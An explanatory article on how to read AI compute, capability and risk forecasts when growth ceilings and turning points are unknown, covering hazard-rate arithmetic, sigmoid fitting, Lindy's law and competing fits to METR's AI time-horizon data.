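# Reporting AI capability and compute trajectories when the peak is unknown

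## What is a risk curve, and which peak is unknown?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often present a trajectory, which is the path of one quantity over time, with estimates for the past and a model's output for the years ahead. The quantity may be the computing effort that goes into an AI system, the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, or the danger it poses. A risk curve is a trajectory of danger that shows the chance of a catastrophe per month or year.

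*AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains a typical trajectory. It tracks the number of arithmetic operations used to train the largest AI models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The study extends that growth at the same pace to 2030, when training a single model would take 10^29 operations, about 1,000 times the figure for the leading models of 2025. The projection ends in 2030 with the number still rising.

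The year 2030 is only the last year the projection covers, so it doesn't indicate where growth ends. The chart is consistent with another fivefold rise in 2031, a slowdown, or a complete stop. Epoch AI says the trend could break even earlier if investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips or electricity run short. AI systems that automate AI research could also speed up growth.

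### What the curves measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts a total, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a machine works. Epoch AI puts the peak performance of the largest AI clusters of 2020 at about 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed a cluster would have to run without a break for more than 3,000 years to perform 10^29 FLOP. (Many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, so a single capital letter can change the meaning of a chart.)

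Compute is an input. Capability is what the trained model can do, and it has no natural unit, so forecasters use stand-ins. One is a capability index, which condenses performance into one number on a scale whose zero and steps its makers choose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an index on which 0 is an AI that fully automates software engineering and 1 is an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan chose the top of the scale, and an AI system could keep improving after reaching it.

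Another stand-in is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, whereas a percentage score on a test can't exceed 100, however much the underlying ability grows.

Compute and capability can follow different trajectories. Epoch AI expects more compute to bring more capability, but it says capabilities might stall near their 2025 level because the algorithms of that time were not general enough. Compute would then keep growing for as long as the funding continued.

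The growth rate of any curve of this kind can be plotted as a second curve. If training compute quadruples each year, its level rises steeply while its growth rate stays flat at a factor of four per year. The two can also move in opposite directions. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, an earlier study by Epoch AI, compares AI's growth with the peak growth rates of other technologies. Mobile phone adoption grew fastest between 1980 and 1987, when it doubled every year. Hardly anyone owned a mobile phone then, and the number of phones kept rising for decades after the growth rate peaked.

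### The hazard rate and how it adds up

A risk curve plots the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The idea comes from insurance and engineering. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, likens the rate to a car speedometer that reads 45 miles per hour at one instant and may read something else at the next. The calculation includes only units that are still working, so a pump that failed last month does not affect this month's rate.

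Anyone plotting a risk curve also has to state which event it covers. Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, caused by any technology. They call the plotted line the "hazard curve". The area under it is the cumulative hazard, H, which is the hazard rate added up over a period.

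To turn H into a probability, cut the period into short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 minus the hazard in that slice, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these numbers. As the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's simple example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the probability over the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. This is below 12 percent because the hazard in the twelfth month matters only if the first eleven months passed safely.

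The correction makes little difference when risk is low but a large difference when risk is high. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.386, and doubling that H raises the probability to about 94 percent. A hazard rate can exceed 1, so it is not a probability either. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard rate ends at 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month.

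These numbers are less reliable than the engineers' numbers because no AI catastrophe of the kind Gan has in mind has happened, so nobody can count them the way a manufacturer counts broken pumps. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that other estimates are much lower. Forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. A risk curve for AI is based on judgment along its whole length, including the past, whereas a compute curve is based on estimates of real training runs up to the present day.

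### Ceiling, inflection point and risk peak

Someone who asks when AI will "peak" may mean the ceiling, the level at which a growing quantity stops rising, or the inflection point, the moment when growth in absolute terms is fastest. In a discussion of danger, the word more likely refers to the risk peak, the moment when the hazard rate is highest.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a capability index is approaching a ceiling of 100, though nobody knows that yet. Suppose also that the hazard rate rises in proportion to the index, and that safety research halves the hazard at any given level of capability each year.

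| Year | Capability index | Gain since the year before | Hazard rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 50 | 23 | 0.0016 |
| 6 | 73 | 23 | 0.0011 |
| 7 | 88 | 15 | 0.0007 |
| 8 | 95 | 7 | 0.0004 |

The index grows fastest around year 5, its inflection point, and is still rising slowly towards its ceiling after year 8. The hazard rate peaks earlier, around year 4, when the index is at 27 and has most of its growth still to come. Safety research alone would halve the hazard rate each year, so the rate rises only while the index more than doubles each year. Between years 4 and 5 the index grows by a factor of only 1.85, and the hazard rate falls from then on.

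If safety research removes only a tenth of the hazard each year instead of half, the risk peak moves to about year 7, well after the inflection point. If safety research achieves nothing, the hazard rate climbs with the index and levels off with it, so there is no risk peak. The ceiling is 100 in every version, so a forecaster who knew the ceiling would still not know when the risk is greatest.

Published models differ in much the same way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology advance forever without a ceiling, and still find that the hazard rate can rise and then fall, because a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. They call this shape an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two hazard functions that rise with consumption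 and never turn down. In one, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount of hazard every year. In the other, it keeps rising but stays below a fixed bound.

In Gan's scenario, at full speed, the hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 over 18 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The final month looks like a risk peak on a chart because the calculation stops there. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends once the index reaches 1, for instance because an AI still under control could help align its successors. For a reader who doubts that assumption, the final month is an end date, like Epoch AI's 2030.

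For AI, all of these peaks are unknown, for different reasons. Early data do not determine the ceiling. An inflection point becomes visible only after growth has slowed, and even then a temporary dip can look like one. The risk peak also depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

### Limits on speed and limits on totals

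Trajectories bend because something limits them, and the kind of limit matters. A rate limit bounds how fast a quantity can grow, while a cumulative limit bounds its total. For a car with enough fuel for 500 kilometres on a road with a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour, the speed limit is a rate limit and the fuel sets a cumulative limit. Neither limit determines the other, but a driver who knows both can work out that the fuel will last five hours at the speed limit.

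The same two limits apply to AI development. Chip factories can deliver only so many chips a year, which is a rate limit on the growth of computing capacity. The stock of public, human-written text is a cumulative limit. Epoch AI estimates it at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and thinks the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, though it expects images, video and machine-generated data to fill the gap. A total can keep rising forever under a rate limit alone, but a cumulative limit must eventually flatten it unless somebody finds a substitute.

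A rule can cap either the hazard rate or the cumulative hazard H over the whole period of danger. The AI Futures Project gives a rate cap of 1 percent per company per month as an example. Converting one kind of cap into the other requires knowing how long the period of danger will last, which nobody knows while the risk peak is unknown.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

A curve that extends into the future can be a projection, a forecast or a scenario. A projection shows what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, if training compute keeps growing at its present pace, the largest model of 2030 will take 10^29 FLOP to train. A forecast gives what its author expects to happen, with a probability. A scenario is one possible path, such as a collapse of investment in 2028 that leaves compute flat for five years, and often has no probability.

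Climate science has long had to distinguish forecasts from projections. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop, and a projection as the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions. The World Bank's climate portal adds that a projection becomes a prediction once somebody calls it "most likely".

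By that test, Epoch AI's line to 2030 is both a projection and a forecast. Much of the text is conditional, with phrases such as "on current trends" and "if they continue". But Epoch AI also says the most likely outcome is that present trends mostly continue. Evidence that growth might stop in 2028 would count against the forecast but not the projection, which only describes what happens if the trends continue.

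The way an author draws the line also matters. The invented index is 2, 5 and 12 in its first three years. An analyst who assumes it will keep multiplying by about 2.4 each year will show about 950 in year 8, while one who assumes a ceiling of 100 will show 95. The choice of axis can also change the impression. The index seems to accelerate until year 5 on an ordinary scale, but the same data bend towards a plateau from the start on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplication.

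In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that models built on compute trends increasingly shape expectations and investment, and that decision-makers are relying on methods that are still at an early stage. They advise planners to use forecasts to lay out situations worth preparing for, instead of optimising around a single date.

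The unknown peak matters for regulation that starts at a compute threshold. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above an estimated 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator who plans to inspect each one will need enough staff for more than 200 models if the trend continues, but for far fewer if it flattens in 2027.

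## Can the peak be read from the data so far?

Usually it cannot. Early on, a quantity that is heading for a ceiling grows at almost the same pace as one that has no ceiling, and measurement errors easily hide the difference. The logistic curve shows why. It is the best-known sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, and forecasters use it for many things that speed up and then level off, such as epidemics, populations and sales of a new product. Its equation is

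y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the quantity, y′ is its increase per unit of time, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate at any moment, k(1 − y/L). While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the quantity grows exponentially at the rate k. Early data therefore reveal k. The ceiling affects growth only through the fraction y/L, which is close to zero whether L is a hundred or a million times the present level.

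### A slowdown too small to see

Suppose a measure of AI capability follows a logistic curve and doubles every 7 months at first. The table shows the doubling time implied by the growth rate at each point on the curve, and how much growth remains.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time in months | Factor still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 100 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 10 |
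| 25% | 9.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 28.0 | 1.3 |

When the measure is at 5 percent of its ceiling, its doubling time is only about eleven days longer than at the start. The measure can still grow by a factor of 20, and the inflection point is two and a half years away. Anybody would notice a doubling time of 14 months, but by then the measure is at the inflection point and can grow only by another factor of 2.

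Real estimates of AI growth are too rough to show a 5 percent slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 to 6.0 months. The longer doubling time exceeds the shorter by 16 percent, about three times the 5 percent slowdown. If growth had slowed from fivefold to fourfold a year, a logistic curve would put compute at 14 percent of its ceiling, and the growth rate would have stayed within Epoch AI's range throughout. Steady growth with no ceiling would fit that range equally well.

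In theory, three exact readings determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, because the curve has three unknowns (k, L and the starting level). *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) confirms that perfect case counts would also determine the final size in a more general version of the curve. But a small error in one reading can greatly change the calculated ceiling. Readings of 1.000, 1.980 and 3.883, taken at equal intervals, imply a ceiling of about 100. If the last reading is 1 percent lower, the implied ceiling drops to 49. If it is 1 percent higher, there is no ceiling, because the three readings describe growth slightly faster than exponential.

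Taking more readings can still leave the peak unknown. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models* (2023), researchers simulated the growth of small balls of cells and took 22 readings from the first five days. From those readings, they could conclude only that the final size had to be larger than any observed so far.

The unit used to measure AI capability can also change the shape of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, comparing how hard the tasks are for AI systems with how long they take people. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes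 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI whose underlying ability improved steadily would move quickly through the easier range and then appear to slow down, even with no ceiling near. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but their result means that a modest change in the doubling time could come from the tasks instead of the AI systems.

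### Ceilings that leave no trace

The logistic curve is a favourable case, because its growth slows a little from the very beginning. Nothing guarantees that a real process behaves this way. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the equation more generally as y′ = k·H(y)·y. H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve it falls in a straight line. They also consider a damping term that stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to fall:

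H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Growth is then purely exponential up to half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot such curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and all four coincide up to 0.25, half the lowest ceiling. An analyst with data up to 0.2 could not tell them apart even with infinitely many error-free readings. The data would not show the inflection point either, since it lies at or beyond half the ceiling.

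A shortage of training data might affect AI in a similar way. A developer that has used a tenth of all human-written text can train as freely as one with an endless supply, so the shortage would not affect the trajectory until the text began to run out.

The same thing happens when the early data come from an unusual group. Sandberg and colleagues simulate two outbreaks, each in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 percent. Immunity and the time people take to become infectious differ both between the groups and between the outbreaks. The two case curves match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Similarly, if enthusiasts buy a new product first and behave differently from everyone else, sales to them contain no information about the size of the mass market.

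Even an observer who has reached the inflection point may not know the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is exactly twice the level at the inflection point, but this rule doesn't hold for lopsided sigmoids. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5 but have ceilings between 0.67 and 1.

Fitting a logistic curve anyway produces a definite estimate of the inflection point, but the estimate tends to be too early. In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues let a disease spread through a population of individuals and fitted a logistic curve to the case count at successive dates. A forecast on day 10 put the inflection point around day 10, and later forecasts kept moving it back until the real one arrived at about day 20.

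Early data contain only one scale, the present level, so fits tend to place the ceiling at about twice that level. On a logistic curve, this puts the inflection point at the present moment. Many successive forecasts of peak oil follow this pattern. The same tendency is a reason for caution about *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), in which sigmoids fitted to METR's time horizons have inflection points in the recent past and the near future.

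### Growth can slow without peaking

A visible slowdown looks like better evidence. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, examined one in data from the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown three days later, and growth in active cases began to slow.

The model divides the population into people who can catch the disease, people in confinement, people who are infected, and people who have recovered or died. People enter confinement at one rate and leave or ignore it at another. If confinement is strong enough, active cases peak and decline. If it is too weak, cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few people are left to infect. Growth slows in both cases, and for a while they look alike.

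Castro and colleagues fitted this model to the official figures up to 29 March. They used a Bayesian method, which yields many sets of parameter values, weighted by how well they agree with the data and with prior assumptions, instead of a single best set. Active cases peaked in only 26 percent of the resulting futures. In the other 74 percent, the measures then in force merely slowed the spread. The band that contained 95 percent of the forecasts had a flattening epidemic at one edge and continued exponential growth at the other. (Their estimate of the peak date necessarily covers only the futures that have a peak.)

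Active cases peaked around 18 April. The 26 percent figure may still have been right, because it assumed unchanged measures, and on 30 March Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think the stricter rules may have played an important role. Any forecast of an AI trajectory has the same weakness, since governments and investors can change their plans after reading it.

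The middle values of the fitted parameters imply a doubling time of less than two days before confinement and about a month once confinement has taken full effect. On most charts, this eighteenfold slowdown would have looked like success, even though the number of active cases would still have been growing.

Poor data were only part of the difficulty. Castro and colleagues also used their model, with those middle values, to generate artificial case counts with no gaps or reporting errors. They then fitted the model to the growing phase of this artificial epidemic. The possible futures again varied widely, and 3 percent of them had the epidemic under control, although the parameters behind the data ruled that out. The future was therefore uncertain even with the correct equations and perfect data. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

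So a lengthening doubling time in AI would be ambiguous. Suppose investors lose some enthusiasm and training compute goes from quadrupling each year to doubling each year. The curve would bend on a logarithmic chart, and a fitted sigmoid would probably show a ceiling not far above the present level. But compute would still be 32 times higher five years later.

Estimates become more reliable once the turning point has passed, though with a delay. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto in 2003, found that its method could detect turning points 5 to 10 days after they occurred. With data up to 25 May, one day after a turning point, the method estimated a maximum of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271. In June it settled near 249, just outside the first range. Health authorities count cases every day, but new measurements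 of AI capability come only when developers release new models, so the delay for AI could easily be a year or more.

Forecasts can remain uncertain even after the peak. When Castro and colleagues repeated their fit with data up to the peak and beyond it, the actual numbers diverged from the most likely path after about two weeks, and the estimated end of the epidemic was uncertain by around three months.

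### Knowledge from outside the curve

Sandberg and colleagues' first and simplest remedy is not to forecast from fitted sigmoids at all. But they concede that businesses and governments often have to decide before the evidence is good. In those cases, they mainly advise finding out what drives the growth and what will stop it, and using facts that the curve doesn't contain.

They test this advice on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They take five noisy readings, the last when the true curve has reached 27 percent of the ceiling, and try to estimate the ceiling from them. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates average 0.88 when the growth rate is unknown and 1.04 when it is known. The better average is weak evidence that knowing the growth rate helps, because their method assumes that the ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2 and would therefore return an average of exactly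 1 with no data at all. The individual estimates also vary more when the growth rate is known.

Facts about the ceiling itself are more useful. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are in the population. If people mix at random and each infected person initially infects R₀ others, the spread starts to decline once 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, or two thirds for an R₀ of 3. Armstrong's blog post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, which preceded the joint paper, concludes that such outside facts can often reveal the ceiling even when the turning point remains very hard to predict. However, R₀ is uncertain early in an epidemic of a new disease, when the forecast would be most useful.

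Outside facts can also help date the turning point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* (2019) studies the Zika epidemic in Brazil. From case counts alone, the estimate of the epidemic's final size settled only after the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and they become scarce from May each year, so the researchers could reason that the turning point would probably come before May 2016. When they fixed the turning point at an assumed date, the estimate settled sooner, and it became more accurate as the assumed date approached the true one.

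If no such fact is available, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound, because early fits are often too low. But if damping is strong at the very start and then eases, the fitted ceiling is more likely to be too high. They also pass on the forecaster Theodore Modis's suggestion to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. A fitted inflection point can also serve as a lower bound, but this is of little use because it means only that the inflection point may still lie ahead.

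Scott Alexander's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) compares AI with the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and, by his account, stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. He thinks an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor. AI forecasters have some of the equivalent facts, such as how quickly companies can build data centres and at what cost. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around a shortage of data, and nobody can say with confidence why larger models keep getting better or whether they will stop improving. Forecasts of compute can therefore rest partly on mechanism, but forecasts of capability have no accepted equivalent of the size of a population.

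### Lindy's law as a fallback

Alexander proposes Lindy's law for processes that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, the only clue to a geyser's time scale is a sign showing how long ago it last erupted. An eruption within the next hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago.

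Alexander applies this to AI's "scaling era", the period in which developers have improved AI mainly by making it bigger. He dates its start to 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026, and by default he expects it to last another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 percent.

That number follows from a simple argument. Suppose that today is a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend ends within two years, its total life is at most nine years, and the seven years so far make up at least 7/9 of it. A random moment has a chance of 1 − 7/9 = 2/9 of falling in the last two ninths of a lifetime, which is about 22 percent. The astrophysicist Gott (1993) made this reasoning famous. In general, the chance that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is

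P = 1/(1 + Y)

For AI, Y is 2/7, which gives a 7/9 chance that the trend survives the two years.

Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. According to Caves (2000), *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, he gave the wall a 50 percent chance of lasting between two years and eight months and 24 years more. The wall came down 20 years later. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the same method gives a 50 percent range of two years and four months to 21 further years, and a 95 percent range of about two months to 273 years.

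The 22 percent also depends on when the trend began. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017, his date for OpenAI's early language model GPT-1, as an alternative. Epoch AI's compute trend goes back to 2010. A much later date could also be justified, because Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and some analysts treat the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 as a new source of growth.

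| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

Someone who wants a high or a low number can get it by choosing the date, and the rule doesn't specify which date to use.

Alexander also assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, and he says that he isn't sure what this means for AI. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of surviving from age 7 to age 9 is (7/9)^α, where the exponent α determines how quickly long lifetimes become rare. The 22 percent requires α = 1, which makes the median remaining life equal to the present age but the mean infinite, because a few extremely long lifetimes dominate it. Lindy's law is often stated in terms of the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals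 from alien technology might last, defines it that way and shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law. If the mean remaining life, rather than the median, equals the present age, α is 2, and the chance that the AI trend ends within two years rises from 22 percent to 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent.

The deepest objection is that once something's age is known, the randomness of the moment at which it was observed no longer affects the calculation. Caves points out that Gott's rule gives a woman at her 50th birthday party a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In a follow-up under the same title, Caves (2008) uses dogs to explain the mistake. In a large group of dogs chosen without regard to age, about half are in the first half of their lives. It doesn't follow that a particular 12-year-old dog has a 50 percent chance of reaching 24, because that chance depends on how long dogs live.

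Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of six dogs older than ten that the dog would not live to twice its current age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying he doesn't do bets. He also argued that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves reckons he would have won every bet.

Caves does, however, show that Gott's rule gives valid predictions if, before learning the age, one assigns each possible lifetime T a probability density proportional to 1/T². This assumption has no built-in time scale, and Caves considers the rule the best bet available when someone really cannot identify one.

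AI progress fails that condition, at least in part. Factories, power stations and data centres take a certain number of years to build, and Epoch AI thinks the largest training runs could exhaust public human-written text before 2030. The trend may well become more fragile every year, because it consumes finite resources and each further year of growth at the present pace takes four to five times as much compute, with the chips, electricity and money to match. Under Gott's rule, by contrast, a trend becomes safer as it gets older, since a seven-year-old trend has a chance of about 1 in 7 per year of ending and a fourteen-year-old trend only about 1 in 14.

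There is also reason to doubt that 2026 is a random moment. People ask how long AI progress will last because it is fast and conspicuous now, and few would have asked in 2012. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott simply assumes humanity will end. That objection matters less here, because Alexander can safely assume that a growth trend will end, since no quantity can grow exponentially forever in a finite world.

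Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof to people who argue that AI will never reach a dangerous level because every exponential eventually flattens. He asks them for either a model of the process or a reason to reject Lindy's law. The rule doesn't need to be precise for that purpose. Even at 54 percent, the least favourable figure in the table, the trend would have nearly an even chance of continuing for two more years.

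It is a far weaker guide to the ceiling, because it concerns time and exponential growth turns small differences in time into huge differences in level. For the capability measure that doubles every 7 months, the 50 percent range of two years and four months to 21 years allows 4 to 36 further doublings. The measure would therefore have only a 50 percent chance of finishing between 16 times and 69 billion times its present level.

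## What happened when a plateau was fitted to AI time horizons?

When METR first measured AI time horizons, in March 2025, it found that they were doubling about every 7 months. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with convincing many people that AI as a whole was advancing exponentially, and with helping to start a campaign to slow AI down. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's measurements and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. Within weeks, new AI models provided a test of that conclusion.

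### METR's exponential

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the right file from a list of four, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals worked on them against the clock for 2,529 hours in total. Twelve leading AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

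p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the model's time horizon. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

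Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. If the two-hour tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. The slope also matters more for extrapolation. By their calculation, halving the horizon of OpenAI's o1 would delay a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

They compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, and both alternatives fitted poorly. They declined to fit a sigmoid because, without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

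### One trend, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time for three windows on both the old and new suites. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the new suite's doubling times. They show the growth per year and how long a 5.3-hour time horizon would become after one year of that growth. METR measured 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

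| Models released since | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, newer suite | Growth per year | 5.3 hours after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The choice of window changes the forecast for late 2026 by a factor of almost five. If horizons had grown exponentially at one constant rate, all three windows would give the same doubling time, apart from noise. Based on the figures, growth seems to have sped up, whereas it would slow down when approaching a plateau.

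How much the growth in time horizons sped up is uncertain. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the 2023 window and none for the 2024 window, which contains the fewest models. Switching task suites also made the trend line steeper for the same models, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. Many models from 2023 and 2024 had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

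The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the speed-up as real but expects a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 110 days, close to the older suite's figure, while the newer figure of 89 days would mean seventeenfold growth. The post expects a slowdown because of limits on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once this takes up a sizable fraction of the computing budget, developers can no longer expand it faster than the budget itself. Kwa and colleagues had also considered that training models to take many steps in a row might give a one-time boost. Under either explanation, growth could slow without reaching a ceiling.

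### The sigmoid fit

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's older suite and kept only the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time. The list runs from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Their simplest curve has three parameters:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

In this equation d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the inflection point. The best fit puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025. On the older suite, METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The fitted ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, so it must be around three to four and a half hours.

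The second model splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The first part, b, is the ability of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of data. The second, r, is the ability to reason step by step before answering, and is included only for models trained to do so. In the main version, both are sigmoids, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

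This model could explain why growth looked exponential. If abilities multiply, a new technology can take over just as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the product of any number of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as one component after another flattens, and levels off after the last. Exponential growth would therefore continue only while new breakthroughs kept arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has to plateau because it has only two components. They leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

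Ge and colleagues also attribute a stronger claim to METR than its paper now contains. They say that appendix D.1 reports a sigmoid fit with an inflection point far in the future, and that METR rules out an early plateau on that basis. In the current version of the METR paper, by Kwa and colleagues, appendix D.1 classifies the mistakes that AI models made. The passage on sigmoids is in appendix H.1 and gives no date for an inflection point. In that version, METR agrees with Ge and colleagues that the data alone cannot rule out a plateau.

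### Why the sigmoid won by 27 to 340

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. The error was 27 for the simple sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Since the horizons are in minutes, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison favours the sigmoid. Both curves were scored on the data used to fit them, and the sigmoid has three parameters to the exponential's two, so it can fit more of the noise. It was also the only curve fitted by minimising this score. METR fitted its line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part model by another method, and it scored 204, much worse than the simple sigmoid.

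The use of raw minutes matters most, because it makes the score depend almost entirely on the last few models. If a curve misses by 20 percent on GPT-4, with a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the older suite, the squared error is about 1.2. The same percentage miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 173 minutes, gives about 1,200. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses would count equally. A curve that matched 14 models exactly and missed the fifteenth by 71 minutes would also score 340.

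Logarithms have the opposite weakness. They give GPT-2's two seconds as much weight as the newest model's hours, so a recent slowdown would barely affect the fitted line. The fairest published comparison is between versions of the two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted by the same method. The version with sigmoids scored 204, one with flexible curves 512, and one with exponentials 2,875. That result favours levelling off, although the score is still in raw minutes and was calculated on the data used for the fit.

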